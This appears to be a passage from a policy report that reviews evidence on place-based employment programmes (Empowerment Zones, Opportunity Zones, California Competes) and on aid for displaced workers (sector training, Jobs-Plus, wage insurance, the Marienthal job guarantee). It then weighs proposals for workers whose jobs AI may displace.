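Bartik (2025) calculated that one project would produce benefits of $3.45 for every dollar of cost in a highly distressed place, but only $1.10 in a booming one, where new jobs mostly attract more people. He put the benefit-cost ratio at 1.32 if house prices respond strongly to population growth and 2.56 if they respond weakly. Higher prices slow job growth and transfer some of the benefit from workers to property owners.

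### Jobs in the Empowerment Zones

The federal Empowerment Zone programme was a large attempt to bring jobs to the kind of neighbourhood Wilson studied. In 1994, the government chose poor areas of Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago, Detroit, New York and Philadelphia–Camden, with about 680,000 residents in all. A firm in a zone could claim up to $3,000 a year for each employee who both lived and worked there. Each zone could also receive $100 million for services such as training and business advice.

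Busso and colleagues compared these areas with others that local governments had nominated but the federal government had rejected or chosen only in later rounds. The zones were somewhat poorer than the comparison areas, so they adjusted for earlier conditions and trends, then compared how much each group changed during the 1990s. They also tested the method on similar neighbourhoods elsewhere in the same counties and found no significant effect after adjustment, which makes it less likely that a citywide boom explains the results.

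| Outcome in the zones | Change relative to similar areas |
|---|---|
| All jobs | +12% to +21% |
| Jobs held by zone residents | +15% to +18% |
| Jobs held by commuters | +6% to +16% |
| Weekly wages of residents working in the zone | +8% to +13% |
| Value of owner-occupied homes | up by nearly a third |
| Rents and population | no clear change |

The ranges come from different ways of adjusting for earlier conditions. The estimates for jobs held by residents and by commuters are imprecise, and most are not statistically significant at the usual level.

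Residents got some of the extra jobs, but most went to people who lived outside the zones. About one in ten people working in the zones lived there, and nearly four in five employed residents worked outside them. Applying the estimated increases to the number of workers in 2000 gives roughly 5,000 to 6,000 extra zone jobs for residents. That is between 10% and 21% of all the extra jobs, and fewer than one for every hundred residents.

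The cost per job therefore depends on whose jobs are counted. Federal spending by 2000 came to about $850 per resident, or roughly $580 million. That is $10,000 to $20,000 for each extra job in the zones, but about $100,000 for each extra zone job held by a resident. The second figure understates the benefit to residents because it leaves out higher wages and any work they found outside the zones.

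Higher house prices mainly helped the 46,000 households that owned their homes, not the 190,000 that rented. The price increase may be overstated, because owners estimated their homes' value themselves and the rise was much smaller among recent buyers. Tenants seem to have avoided large rent increases, at least up to 2000.

### Why other researchers are less impressed

*Lessons Learned and Ignored in U.S. Place-Based Policymaking* (Freedman and Neumark, 2024) describes several less favourable studies. Andrew Hanson found little evidence that Empowerment Zones increased employment. He and Shawn Rohlin found that areas just outside the zones lost firms and jobs, and that these losses could be almost as large as the gains inside. A shop that moves across the street to claim a tax credit raises employment in the zone without raising it in the city as a whole.

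Reynolds and Rohlin found that the benefits went mainly to skilled, well-paid people, some of whom had probably moved in, while the poorest residents gained nothing or lost out. The population figures in the favourable study do not rule this out. Total population hardly changed, but the share of residents with degrees rose by about two percentage points, so newcomers may have replaced some poorer residents by 2000.

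State programmes, usually known as enterprise zones, have a weaker record. A study of 13 of them found no positive effect on average. In California, firms could claim credits for people they had hired up to four years earlier, so the state sometimes paid for hires that firms had made without knowing about the credit.

Freedman and Neumark consider the federal programme's effect unsettled. Its large grants may have made it more effective than the state zones, since later Empowerment Zones without such grants had smaller effects or none. But the later zones were also in different places, and six original zones are too few to separate the effect of the grants from that of the tax credits.

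### Opportunity Zones and the people who moved in

Opportunity Zones, created by the 2017 tax law, reward investors instead of employers. People who put their capital gains into a designated area can delay some tax on those gains, and pay none on the new investment's growth if they hold the investment for ten years. Governors chose the 8,764 zones, mostly from low-income census tracts. NBER's *Employment Outcomes in Opportunity Zones* puts the cost to the US Treasury at $8.2 billion for 2020 to 2024.

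Investors do not have to hire anyone to get the tax break, and some used it to build student housing. Students have low incomes, so areas near universities can look poorer than they are.

Many of the chosen areas were already improving, so simple comparisons are misleading. In one early study, residents' employment seemed to rise and poverty to fall after designation. Both changes disappeared when the researchers compared the zones with eligible areas that had been improving at the same rate. The effect on residents' employment rate was close to zero, and an increase of more than 0.2 percentage points was unlikely. But the study covered only the first year and a half.

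*Understanding the Employment Effects of Opportunity Zones* (Freedman, Kouchekinia and Neumark, 2025) followed the programme for longer, comparing 6,866 zones with 20,522 eligible tracts that governors had not chosen. Jobs in the zones rose by 1.3%, according to Hagar and Skinner, but losses in nearby low-income communities offset much of the gain. More residents of the zones eventually had jobs too, but those jobs were outside the zones, and changes in the population suggest that newcomers held them.

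Other researchers have found larger effects on the number of jobs. One study estimated that employment in metropolitan zones grew 3.0 to 4.5 percentage points more over two years than it otherwise would have. Even if that is right, it does not show that the original residents benefited. A neighbourhood's employment rate can rise because working people move in, just as average incomes rose on the HOPE VI sites.

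### Getting more jobs for the money

A hiring tax credit wastes money when it goes to firms that would have hired anyway. Studies often estimate that more than 90% of credits do. At 90%, a government that offers $3,000 per worker spends $30,000 for each job it adds.

California tried to reduce this waste when it replaced its enterprise zones in 2013. Under the new programme, California Competes, firms state how many jobs they promise to create and how large a tax credit they want. Officials rank the bids by cost, then favour firms whose plans seem most likely to depend on the money. Firms receive the credit only after meeting their targets, and the state can take it back if the jobs do not last.

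Researchers compared firms on either side of the cut-off in this ranking, because these firms should be similar apart from their chance of an award. Two years later, employment was about 30% higher at firms that received an award, or about half that in more cautious estimates. Another study put the cost at $3,315 per job, though the true cost would be higher if some of the jobs had moved from elsewhere in the state.

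These jobs cost little to create, but California Competes gives only some priority to poor areas. The new workers lived in many neighbourhoods, and those with more schooling gained most. Officials who choose the firms most likely to expand may send money to places that need it less. Coughter's summary of Freedman and Neumark (2026), *Can We Build More Effective Place-Based Policies?*, describes this as a conflict between making the economy more productive and helping people in distressed places.

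Bartik favours customised services, which help smaller firms with problems such as training staff or finding new markets. In an interview reposted by Giving Compass, he estimated that these services create five to ten times as many jobs per dollar as business tax incentives. California's low cost per job suggests that a well-designed tax credit may narrow the gap.

Tax breaks are still popular. The American Economic Association's *Reviving distressed communities* (2020) put spending on business incentives at nearly $50 billion a year, much of it outside the places that most need jobs. Bartik's slides for Michigan State University suggest that tax breaks remain popular because the small firms that use customised services have less political influence than the large firms that seek tax breaks.

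Creating jobs at lower cost does not guarantee that jobless residents get them. *Federal and state governments can help solve the employment problems of people* (Bartik, 2025) therefore recommends pairing services for firms with individual help for job seekers.

### Do rules about local hiring work?

Governments can also make the subsidy depend on whom a firm hires. The original Empowerment Zone credit did this, and most estimates of job growth in the zones are higher for residents than for commuters. We would expect that if the rule worked, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference, and the grants could also have contributed.

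Texas's enterprise zone programme required 25–35% of a participating firm's new recruits to be disadvantaged or live in a zone. A comparison of areas that narrowly qualified as zones with areas that narrowly missed found a modest increase in residents' employment. But the firms that joined were disproportionately large retail chains, probably because they already hired many low-paid workers. A hiring rule like this may therefore attract employers who can easily meet it without persuading others to change how they recruit.

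The New Markets Tax Credit, a federal subsidy for investment in poor areas, does not require the businesses it supports to hire local residents. Many of the people those businesses hired lived in better-off places. This is consistent with hiring rules helping residents, but the programme differs from those with such rules in too many other ways to show how much the rules help.

Subsidies can also harm the people they are meant to help. In an experiment published in 1985, Gary Burtless found that welfare recipients with vouchers for a hiring subsidy were less likely to find work than those without them. Employers may have taken the voucher as a sign of a bad worker, whereas they take a referral as a sign of a good one.

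### Did one hire lead to another?

On Wilson's account, local hiring should also help other residents find work, because each resident who gets a job becomes a job contact for others. A credit for each resident hired could strengthen this effect by giving employers a reason to ask new workers about neighbours who need jobs.

The evaluations of these programmes measured jobs, wages and house prices, but not who told whom about a vacancy. California Competes produced roughly three additional jobs for every subsidised one. These additional jobs may not be the result of referrals, because new workers spending their wages locally and growing firms buying more from suppliers could also have created them.

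Any effect of contacts in the Empowerment Zones would have been hard to detect. If the Italian estimate for former colleagues applied to all the residents of a zone, a one-percentage-point rise in employment would add only another 0.18 points through contacts. The effect would be easier to detect if hiring were concentrated. If a firm hired 100 of the 1,000 adults on a housing estate where most knew each other, the same estimate would imply about 18 further jobs. This is only a rough guide, because the Italian workers had recently lost jobs and knew their contacts from work.

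Researchers could test this properly with employment records, by checking whether a subsidised firm's later recruits were unusually likely to be neighbours or former colleagues of its first local recruits, and comparing them with recruits at a similar firm that narrowly missed a subsidy. They would also need to check whether these people would otherwise have been jobless, since referrals often affect which job someone gets rather than whether they have one.

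### Plans for places exposed to AI

In November 2026, Brookings' *How new governors and legislators can ready their states* recommended that states build their AI economies on workers' skills, industry's adoption of AI, and physical infrastructure. Past programmes provide some evidence for investing in skills and infrastructure. *Do Place-Based Policies Matter?* (Neumark and Simpson, 2015) found better evidence for infrastructure spending and university research than for enterprise zones, and the most successful Empowerment Zones combined tax credits with grants.

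Encouraging firms to adopt AI is a less certain way to create jobs. A local manufacturer might win more orders and hire more people, but an insurer might need fewer clerks. Adoption could make both firms more productive while leaving the town with fewer openings for the people most at risk.

In *AI Is Exposing America's Broken Jobs System*, Lalla (2026) proposes regional organisations that bring employers, colleges and public agencies together. He also wants training that employers help design, benefits that help people move quickly into new work, and shared hiring data. He thinks AI companies should help pay. The shared data could be particularly useful for spotting a hiring freeze early.

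Lalla reports that an organisation he founded in Tulsa is "catalyzing up to 70,000 jobs", but he does not compare Tulsa with similar cities or show how many of the jobs went to residents who were out of work. Such an organisation might replace missing job contacts if employers trusted its recommendations, but bringing local leaders together does not by itself give a laid-off clerk someone to vouch for them.

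Scale is another problem. The National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States' Efforts* (2026) describes support for developing state AI policies. Divided equally among 50 states, $1 million would be $20,000 each. That may help officials write a plan, but a single Empowerment Zone received a block grant of $100 million. Bartik also thinks politics and the federal budget make large-scale federal help difficult.

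Governments would also have to choose places differently. Bartik (2024), in *How place-based policies can help American workers thrive*, classes a local job market as severely distressed if its employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 is in the lowest tenth. This is a sensible measure of lasting joblessness, but it leaves out nearly all the young workers for whom AI already seems to be reducing openings. It would also miss a prosperous city in the first years of a decline. Poverty rates, by contrast, can make a college town eligible because of its students' low incomes, even if the money does nothing for its secretaries and office clerks.

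AI could also weaken the argument that moving jobs to distressed places raises total employment. In the example of the 100 jobs, most people in the booming city could find other work. If AI had reduced hiring there too, more of them would stay jobless, and putting the jobs in the distressed town would raise total employment by less. States would then be competing more directly for the same jobs.

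### Can data centres replace the lost jobs?

Data centres bring large investments, but Hicks points out that most need almost no workers once they are running. Building them temporarily employs more people, though specialist crews may come from outside the area. Local builders could make useful contacts on the site, but those contacts would mostly know of construction jobs, which may not suit a former claims clerk.

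Tax breaks for investment make the problem worse because they reward spending on equipment. Freedman and Neumark note that such incentives can lead firms to use more capital and fewer workers. A state that subsidises a data centre according to its cost could therefore spend heavily to create very few jobs.

A data centre's best chance of creating lasting local jobs is probably through the taxes it pays. A town could use the money to hire teachers, care workers or clerks, and could fill some of those jobs with residents. A town that has waived those taxes to attract the data centre will not have that money.

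## What has helped displaced people who lack job contacts?

A tax break can bring an employer to a town, but the employer may not hire the people who most need work. Other programmes help job seekers directly, for example by training them, recommending them to employers or driving them to work. Researchers have tested many of these programmes in randomised trials, where a lottery decides which applicants get a place. The applicants who get a place should otherwise be like those who don't, so a clear difference between the two groups later is good evidence of the programme's effect.

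### Organisations that vouch for job seekers

Sector programmes train people for particular occupations in an industry that is hiring locally, such as health care or computing. Community organisations usually run them. Staff ask employers what skills they need, screen applicants, train those who pass and help them find jobs. They then keep in touch with the worker and the employer. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) note in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* that staff also vouch for participants, much as a well-placed friend would.

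A review of four training trials with 6,465 participants found that people who won a place earned 14–38% more in the year after training than those who did not.

One of these trials, WorkAdvance, shows how much results can vary. It enrolled 2,564 people between 2011 and 2013 at four organisations that followed the same basic model. The seventh-year results come from *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*, by MDRC, the research organisation that ran the trial. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

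| Organisation | Field | Rise in share working in that field after two years | Change in yearly earnings, years 2–3 | Change in earnings, year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | Computing | 42 points* | +$4,877 (31%)* | +14%* |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | 18 points* | +$1,532 (12%) | Not significant |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transport, manufacturing | 23 points* | +$870 (6%) | Not significant |
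| St. Nicks Alliance, New York | Environmental clean-up, pest control | 11 points* | −$90 (−1%) | Not significant |

All four organisations moved people into the fields they had trained for, but some of those fields paid badly. Many Per Scholas participants became computer support specialists, an occupation that paid about $49,000 a year on average. The most common job in Towards Employment's fields was personal care aide, which paid about $13,000.

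Sector training has done more to get people better jobs than to get them into work. Across the four organisations, participants worked in 5% more quarters than the control group in years 2 and 3, and earned 13% more. By year 7, none of the four had a significant effect on employment. These results therefore provide little evidence on how to help the long-term jobless people Wilson described.

Project QUEST has the longest record. It helped low-income adults in San Antonio, most of them Hispanic women, study full-time at local colleges for health care jobs such as nursing. Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST* (2024) reports that the support lasted 23 months on average and cost about $14,400 per person. Participants earned slightly less than the control group for the first two years, when most were studying. In years 9 to 14 they earned 15–20% more, or about $6,000 a year, although the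 results for the last two years are not statistically significant. The trial had only 410 participants in one city, so replicating the results elsewhere would make the evidence much stronger.

Year Up, a programme for people aged 18 to 24, had the largest gains. Participants spend six months in class and six months as interns, often at large companies. In the fifth year, they earned 34% more than the control group. An internship lets an employer see someone work before offering a permanent job, so a recommendation matters less.

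### Is it the training or the introduction?

Sector programmes choose their applicants carefully. WorkAdvance organisations set reading and maths tests, required drug tests and expected people to attend interviews and information sessions. The control group had passed the same screening before the lottery, so the programmes' results do not come simply from picking abler people.

Screening may still help those who get a place. An organisation that has tested its applicants can tell an employer something about each person it sends, much as a referral does in Montgomery's model. People who lost the lottery had passed the same tests, but had nobody to tell employers that they had. An organisation can also take risks in recommending people that Smith's low-paid interviewees could not, because employers can still take its earlier successes into account if one recruit turns out badly.

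Introducing people to employers does not seem to be enough on its own. Towards Employment and Madison Strategies at first tried to place about half their participants in jobs before training them. Staff found that this worked poorly and switched to training people first. Later participants gained more, but the difference could be due to chance or to the organisations' greater experience by then. Katz and colleagues cautiously conclude that training is essential and that help with placement probably makes it more valuable.

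Three later trials of health care programmes support the case for training, although they found no detectable gain in earnings over three years. Participants received little more training than the control groups, and the programmes seem to have aimed at worse-paid jobs than Project QUEST did.

Screening also excludes many of the people Wilson was most concerned about. Almost everyone in the four trials had a high school diploma or an equivalent certificate, but many jobless men in inner-city Chicago had neither.

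A participant may also take a job that another applicant would have got. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help with job searches displaced other job seekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. They expect sector programmes to displace fewer job seekers because these programmes train people for work where employers are short of staff. That reason would no longer apply if AI reduced hiring in the chosen field.

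### Teaching people to use LinkedIn

Job seekers can also try to find useful contacts themselves. *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities* (Wheeler, Garlick and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,638 disadvantaged young people in four South African cities. All were taking a full-time course of six to eight weeks, mostly to prepare for call-centre jobs. Half of the 30 classes, chosen at random, also spent about four hours learning to use LinkedIn. They learned to write a profile, look up employers, connect with former students and ask their course manager for a public recommendation.

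At the end of the course, 77% of people in these classes had jobs, compared with 70% in the others, and the gap lasted at least a year. The training cost about $48 per person after adjusting for local prices. Wheeler and colleagues estimate that it raised earnings over the year by 8 to 23 times its cost.

It is less clear that new contacts were the reason. People who took the training made more connections, including with managers, but not more at their new employer before starting work there. They also looked at more profiles and job advertisements, so they may simply have known more about the firms they applied to.

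The extra jobs came from applications that people made through the course, which had long-standing links with employers. Four hours of LinkedIn training might do much less for someone applying alone.

### Helping a whole housing development

Jobs-Plus, which ran from 1998 to 2003 in public housing in six American cities, came closest to testing Wilson's ideas. Its designers drew on his work and hoped that higher employment would improve other parts of residents' lives. According to Bloom, Riccio and Verma (2005), in *Promoting Work in Public Housing*, it offered every working-age resident without a disability:

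- help with job searches, training, child care and transport;
- rents that rose more slowly than usual, or not at all, when residents earned more;
- support from neighbours, who were encouraged to pass on news of jobs.

In each city, a lottery chose one development from two or three similar ones, and the others served as a comparison. The table shows how residents' earnings differed from those in the comparison developments. It includes people who later moved away.

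| Cities | How fully the programme ran | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Dayton, Los Angeles, St. Paul | Fully | +14% ($1,141 a year) in 2000–03 |
| Seattle | Fully, until redevelopment displaced residents | +7% in the first full year and nearly +11% in the next, then none |
| Baltimore, Chattanooga | Only partly | None |
| All six | | +6% ($498 a year) in 2000–03 |

The Seattle figures come from a separate report by MDRC, which also evaluated Jobs-Plus. A grant from HOPE VI, another federal programme, paid for the redevelopment that disrupted Jobs-Plus there.

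In the three cities where Jobs-Plus ran in full throughout, the share of residents in work rose by an estimated 4.6 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Earnings rose for many groups of residents, especially immigrant men. Hispanic men in Los Angeles earned 28% more than those in the comparison development, and Southeast Asian men in St. Paul earned 21% more.

The gains seem to have lasted. CLPHA, an association of large public housing authorities, reports that in a follow-up published in 2010, residents in these three cities earned 16% more. They were still ahead in earnings and employment between 2017 and 2019.

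The same long-term study found negative effects in cities that had not fully run the programme. It seems unlikely that a partly run programme would still be harming people two decades later. Each city had only one Jobs-Plus development, so unrelated differences between developments may explain some of the negative results and some of the positive ones.

MDRC's *A Platform for Supporting Work* reports that the first 24 sites to receive new federal grants to repeat the programme did not match the results of the successful original sites. The new sites reached a smaller share of residents than the original sites, which reached nearly everyone in the development, and MDRC suggests that this may be why they failed. If so, the programme will work only where local officials can keep up an unusual effort. The original sites took more than two years to get it running.

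Jobs-Plus cannot show how much job news from neighbours helped, because residents also received training and lower rents. Bloom and colleagues think the rent changes caused much of the increase in earnings. The results fit Calvó-Armengol and Jackson's argument for helping people who know each other, but lower rents could have raised earnings even if neighbours never discussed work. Surveys found no improvement in safety, hardship or other living conditions in the developments.

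### Driving people to suburban jobs

Bridges to Work tested the simpler idea that inner-city residents needed a way to reach the suburbs. HUD, the federal housing department, helped plan the experiment from 1993 and noted that public transport mostly served suburban commuters travelling into the city.

*Seeking A Sustainable Journey to Work* followed more than 1,800 applicants. Half of them, chosen at random, received transport, help finding a job and other support for up to 18 months. They did no better in employment or earnings than the other half, and the results were similar in every city.

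The experiment is evidence against the view that inner-city job seekers mainly lacked transport. Participants also had help finding jobs, so it is further evidence that a placement service achieves little unless it is combined with something else, such as training that employers value.

### Retraining and wage insurance after layoffs

Trade Adjustment Assistance was the main American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for up to three years of training and extended workers' unemployment benefits while they trained (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021). Workers qualified only if the Department of Labor certified that trade had caused their layoff. The department stopped accepting new cases in 2022, when the programme's legal authority lapsed.

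Researchers disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance worked. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which urged Congress to end the programme, cites four evaluations that found it did not improve participants' employment. The latest, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues' *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2012), compared participants with other people claiming unemployment benefits. This may make the programme look less effective than it was, because workers whose whole industry is shrinking probably have worse prospects than other claimants.

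Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by comparing people who had all applied. Cases went to the department's investigators almost at random, and some investigators approved more cases than others. Two groups of laid-off workers with equally strong cases could therefore get different decisions because one had a more lenient investigator. Hyman found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that time. The method applies to borderline cases, so the benefit could be different for workers whose claims were obviously strong.

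The programme also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It covered half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year. Someone who had earned $45,000 and took a job paying $35,000 would receive $5,000 a year for two years.

The age limit allowed a fair comparison between workers just above and just below 50. In *Wage Insurance*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the first two years after a layoff and earned more in the long run. According to their research paper, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, they earned more mainly because they spent less time out of work. The government saved money overall because these workers claimed fewer benefits and paid more tax.

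Wage insurance may help people keep the contacts they have, although it does not itself provide any. Someone who soon accepts a lower-paid job meets new colleagues and avoids a long gap in their work record. The study did not measure contacts, so this is an inference from the models of job networks.

### Guaranteed work in Marienthal

Marienthal, an Austrian factory settlement near Vienna, has been the site of two famous studies of unemployment. Its textile factory closed in 1929–30, and most families lost their only wage. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, reports that residents became less active, although they had more free time. Library loans fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free, and people withdrew from clubs and politics. The study had no comparison village, but its findings suggest that people can lose touch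 with others after a factory closes even if nobody moves away.

In October 2020, the public employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. People qualified after nine months without work and could refuse the offer without losing benefits (Kasy and Lehner 2022, slides). Participants received up to eight weeks of preparation. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, while others joined a new social enterprise that offered work such as child care, gardening and carpentry. Participants could also propose their own projects.

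Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the guarantee in three ways:

- They put similar participants into pairs and drew lots to decide who in each pair started first.
- They compared the town with a weighted combination of other towns that had followed a similar path before the programme.
- They compared participants with similar people in other towns.

Participants were better off financially and reported greater wellbeing, but their physical health did not improve. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, in part necessarily, because the programme hired the long-term unemployed. The evaluation found no sign that other residents lost work as a result. In an earlier version of the study, Kasy and Lehner (2022) reported that total unemployment fell slightly less than long-term unemployment.

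Future participants reported higher wellbeing, social status and inclusion before they started work. The promise of a job seems to have helped them feel less cut off, and the change cannot have come from new colleagues. But people can feel included without knowing anyone who can recommend them for a job. Workers at the social enterprise may also have met mainly other formerly unemployed people, which would limit its value as a source of job contacts.

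### What could help office workers?

Most of these trials enrolled people quite unlike the clerical and professional workers whom AI might displace. Even after their 31% gain, Per Scholas participants earned about $20,600 a year on average, counting those without work as well. A full-time secretary usually earns far more, so a course that raises a low earner's pay could still leave a displaced secretary with a large pay cut.

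Several of the successful courses also prepared people for work that AI can increasingly do. Per Scholas trained computer support staff, Year Up placed people in computing and business jobs, and the South African course prepared people for call centres. In one of the trials Katz and colleagues reviewed, a Boston programme trained people for clerical jobs in medical offices and raised their earnings by at least 27% in the second year. Organisations could still ask employers what they need, as these courses did, but they would have to choose different occupations and be ready to change them.

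Project QUEST may be the best model for some clerical workers, because it trained people for nursing, which requires physical care, and because most of its participants were women, as are most of the clerical workers at risk. But two years of full-time study is hard to afford without savings, and a 58-year-old receptionist would have little time to earn back the lost income.

Wage insurance would suit that receptionist better, provided there was a lower-paid job to take. It would not help a 23-year-old who has never had an office job, because there is no previous wage to insure. An internship like Year Up's would be more useful to them, if employers still took interns while hiring few beginners.

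Aid that depends on proving the cause of a layoff would be hard to administer. Investigators could check whether imports had risen in a factory's industry, but it can be hard to tell whether AI is responsible, as Charter's closure in Appleton shows. If a firm stops hiring without laying anyone off, there is no laid-off worker to certify. A scheme open to everyone who loses a job would avoid disputes about whether AI was the cause, but it would still miss people who never got a job.

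Jobs-Plus would be harder to adapt for office workers, since most of them do not live in the same housing development or pay rent that depends on their earnings. But the staff of a closing office know each other, so an agency could help them as a group before they lose touch. Nobody seems to have tested this, and colleagues with the same skills might compete for the same few vacancies.

### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

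The American safety net does not fit the pattern of job losses seen so far. Casselman (2026), in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*, reports that unemployment insurance, which lasts up to 26 weeks in most states, is unlikely to cover many of the workers most at risk. People looking for their first job usually do not qualify.

Most proposals in Congress focus on training and information. The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, described in Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026), would fund pilot training programmes for workers at risk from AI. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would set up a national board to support training. PolicyRisk (2026), a website that summarises legislation, says the Act would also provide individual training accounts and help employers retain staff or move them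 to other work. Temporary tax changes for AI data centres would help pay for it.

PolicyRisk says Warner's bill would give recent graduates priority, which makes sense because the measured shortfall in employment is among the young. The training accounts are harder to defend on past evidence. An account pays for a course, but it does not provide screening, information about what employers want or a recommendation for a job. The bill's support for moving staff within a firm may be more promising, because the employer already knows the worker and needs no referral.

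Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* identifies sector programmes as the approach that worked, with earnings gains of 11% to 40%. Success was less dependable in WorkAdvance and in the attempts to repeat Jobs-Plus than this suggests.

Under the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, the government would collect data on AI-related layoffs and forecast employment by occupation. According to PolicyRisk, firms announcing mass layoffs would have to say whether AI was a substantial factor, and the government would study a new "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program". Better notices could make it easier to decide who qualifies for aid, but firms would be reporting their own motives, and a hiring freeze would not trigger a notice.

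The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) argues that any new assistance should arrive quickly and combine income with help finding work. The evidence supports both points. Wage insurance worked mainly by getting people back to work sooner, and income support would make a long course like Project QUEST's more affordable. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* calls the current bills first steps and recommends strengthening unemployment insurance and adopting policies that can expand if AI's effects grow.

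A House proposal from September 2026 would build in such an expansion. According to Fortune (2026), the proposal would tax large AI companies, raise the rate automatically if unemployment climbed, and spend the money on creating jobs in construction, child care and care for older people. It comes closest of the current proposals to the Marienthal guarantee, because it would add jobs instead of helping people compete for existing ones. But a general rise in unemployment is a poor trigger for local help, because the tax would not rise if one town lost its main offices while the national rate barely moved. The new jobs would also have to be open to people without contacts. The Marienthal guarantee achieved this by offering a job to everyone who had been out of work long enough.
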